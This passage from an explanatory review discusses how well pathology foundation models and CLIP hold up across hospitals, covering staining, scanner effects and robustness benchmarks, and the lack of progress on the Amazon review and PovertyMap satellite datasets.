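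Training on more data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in the 20-model study. It also notes that correcting both the stain colours and the features still left a drop in accuracy between hospitals. Hospitals evidently differ in more than colour. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) also found that staining alone doesn't explain the hospital information in these models' features.

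A model can encode the hospital and still be accurate, because a classifier can ignore that information. The information becomes harmful when the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, for example if one hospital supplied most of the tumours. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches at every hospital, which removes the simplest version of this problem. CLIP's 96% accuracy at the fifth hospital may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on harder diagnoses with less balanced data.

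*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) measured the loss of accuracy more directly, on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. Foundation models did better than older networks, but even the best lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several other institutions. Scanner differences were a major cause. Adding a few slides from outside institutions to the classifier's training data greatly reduced the loss. Similarly, on Camelyon17, one slide from the fifth hospital raised accuracy by about 12 points.

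Newer models may be more robust. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its models are the most robust so far, but Aignostics helped to create both Atlas 2 and the PathoROB benchmark, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the benchmarks' rankings were very similar, with a correlation of about 0.90. Some models therefore seem to be more robust in general, not just on one set of slides.

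Researchers are also returning to methods that reduce the hospital's influence, now starting from foundation models. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) adds robustness penalties when training a classifier on features from these models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten of the models. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. The decisive test is accuracy at hospitals that supplied none of the training slides, because features can contain less hospital information without leading to better diagnoses.

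### Little progress on Amazon and PovertyMap

The gains from CLIP and pathology models don't extend to Amazon, where the input is text. The best methods come within about a point of ordinary training in accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile. A targeted augmentation would have to rewrite a review in another customer's style without changing its rating, and it couldn't correct for customers' different rating standards. Even when Sagawa and colleagues trained on extra labelled reviews from the test users, accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

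Neither the invariance methods nor unlabelled images have improved the official score on PovertyMap. CLIP is a poor fit because it takes ordinary colour photos, and PovertyMap's images have eight channels. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* includes the dataset but uses only three of the channels, so its results aren't directly comparable with the original baselines. A targeted augmentation would also be hard to design, because a developer would first have to know which signs of wealth mean the same thing in every country.
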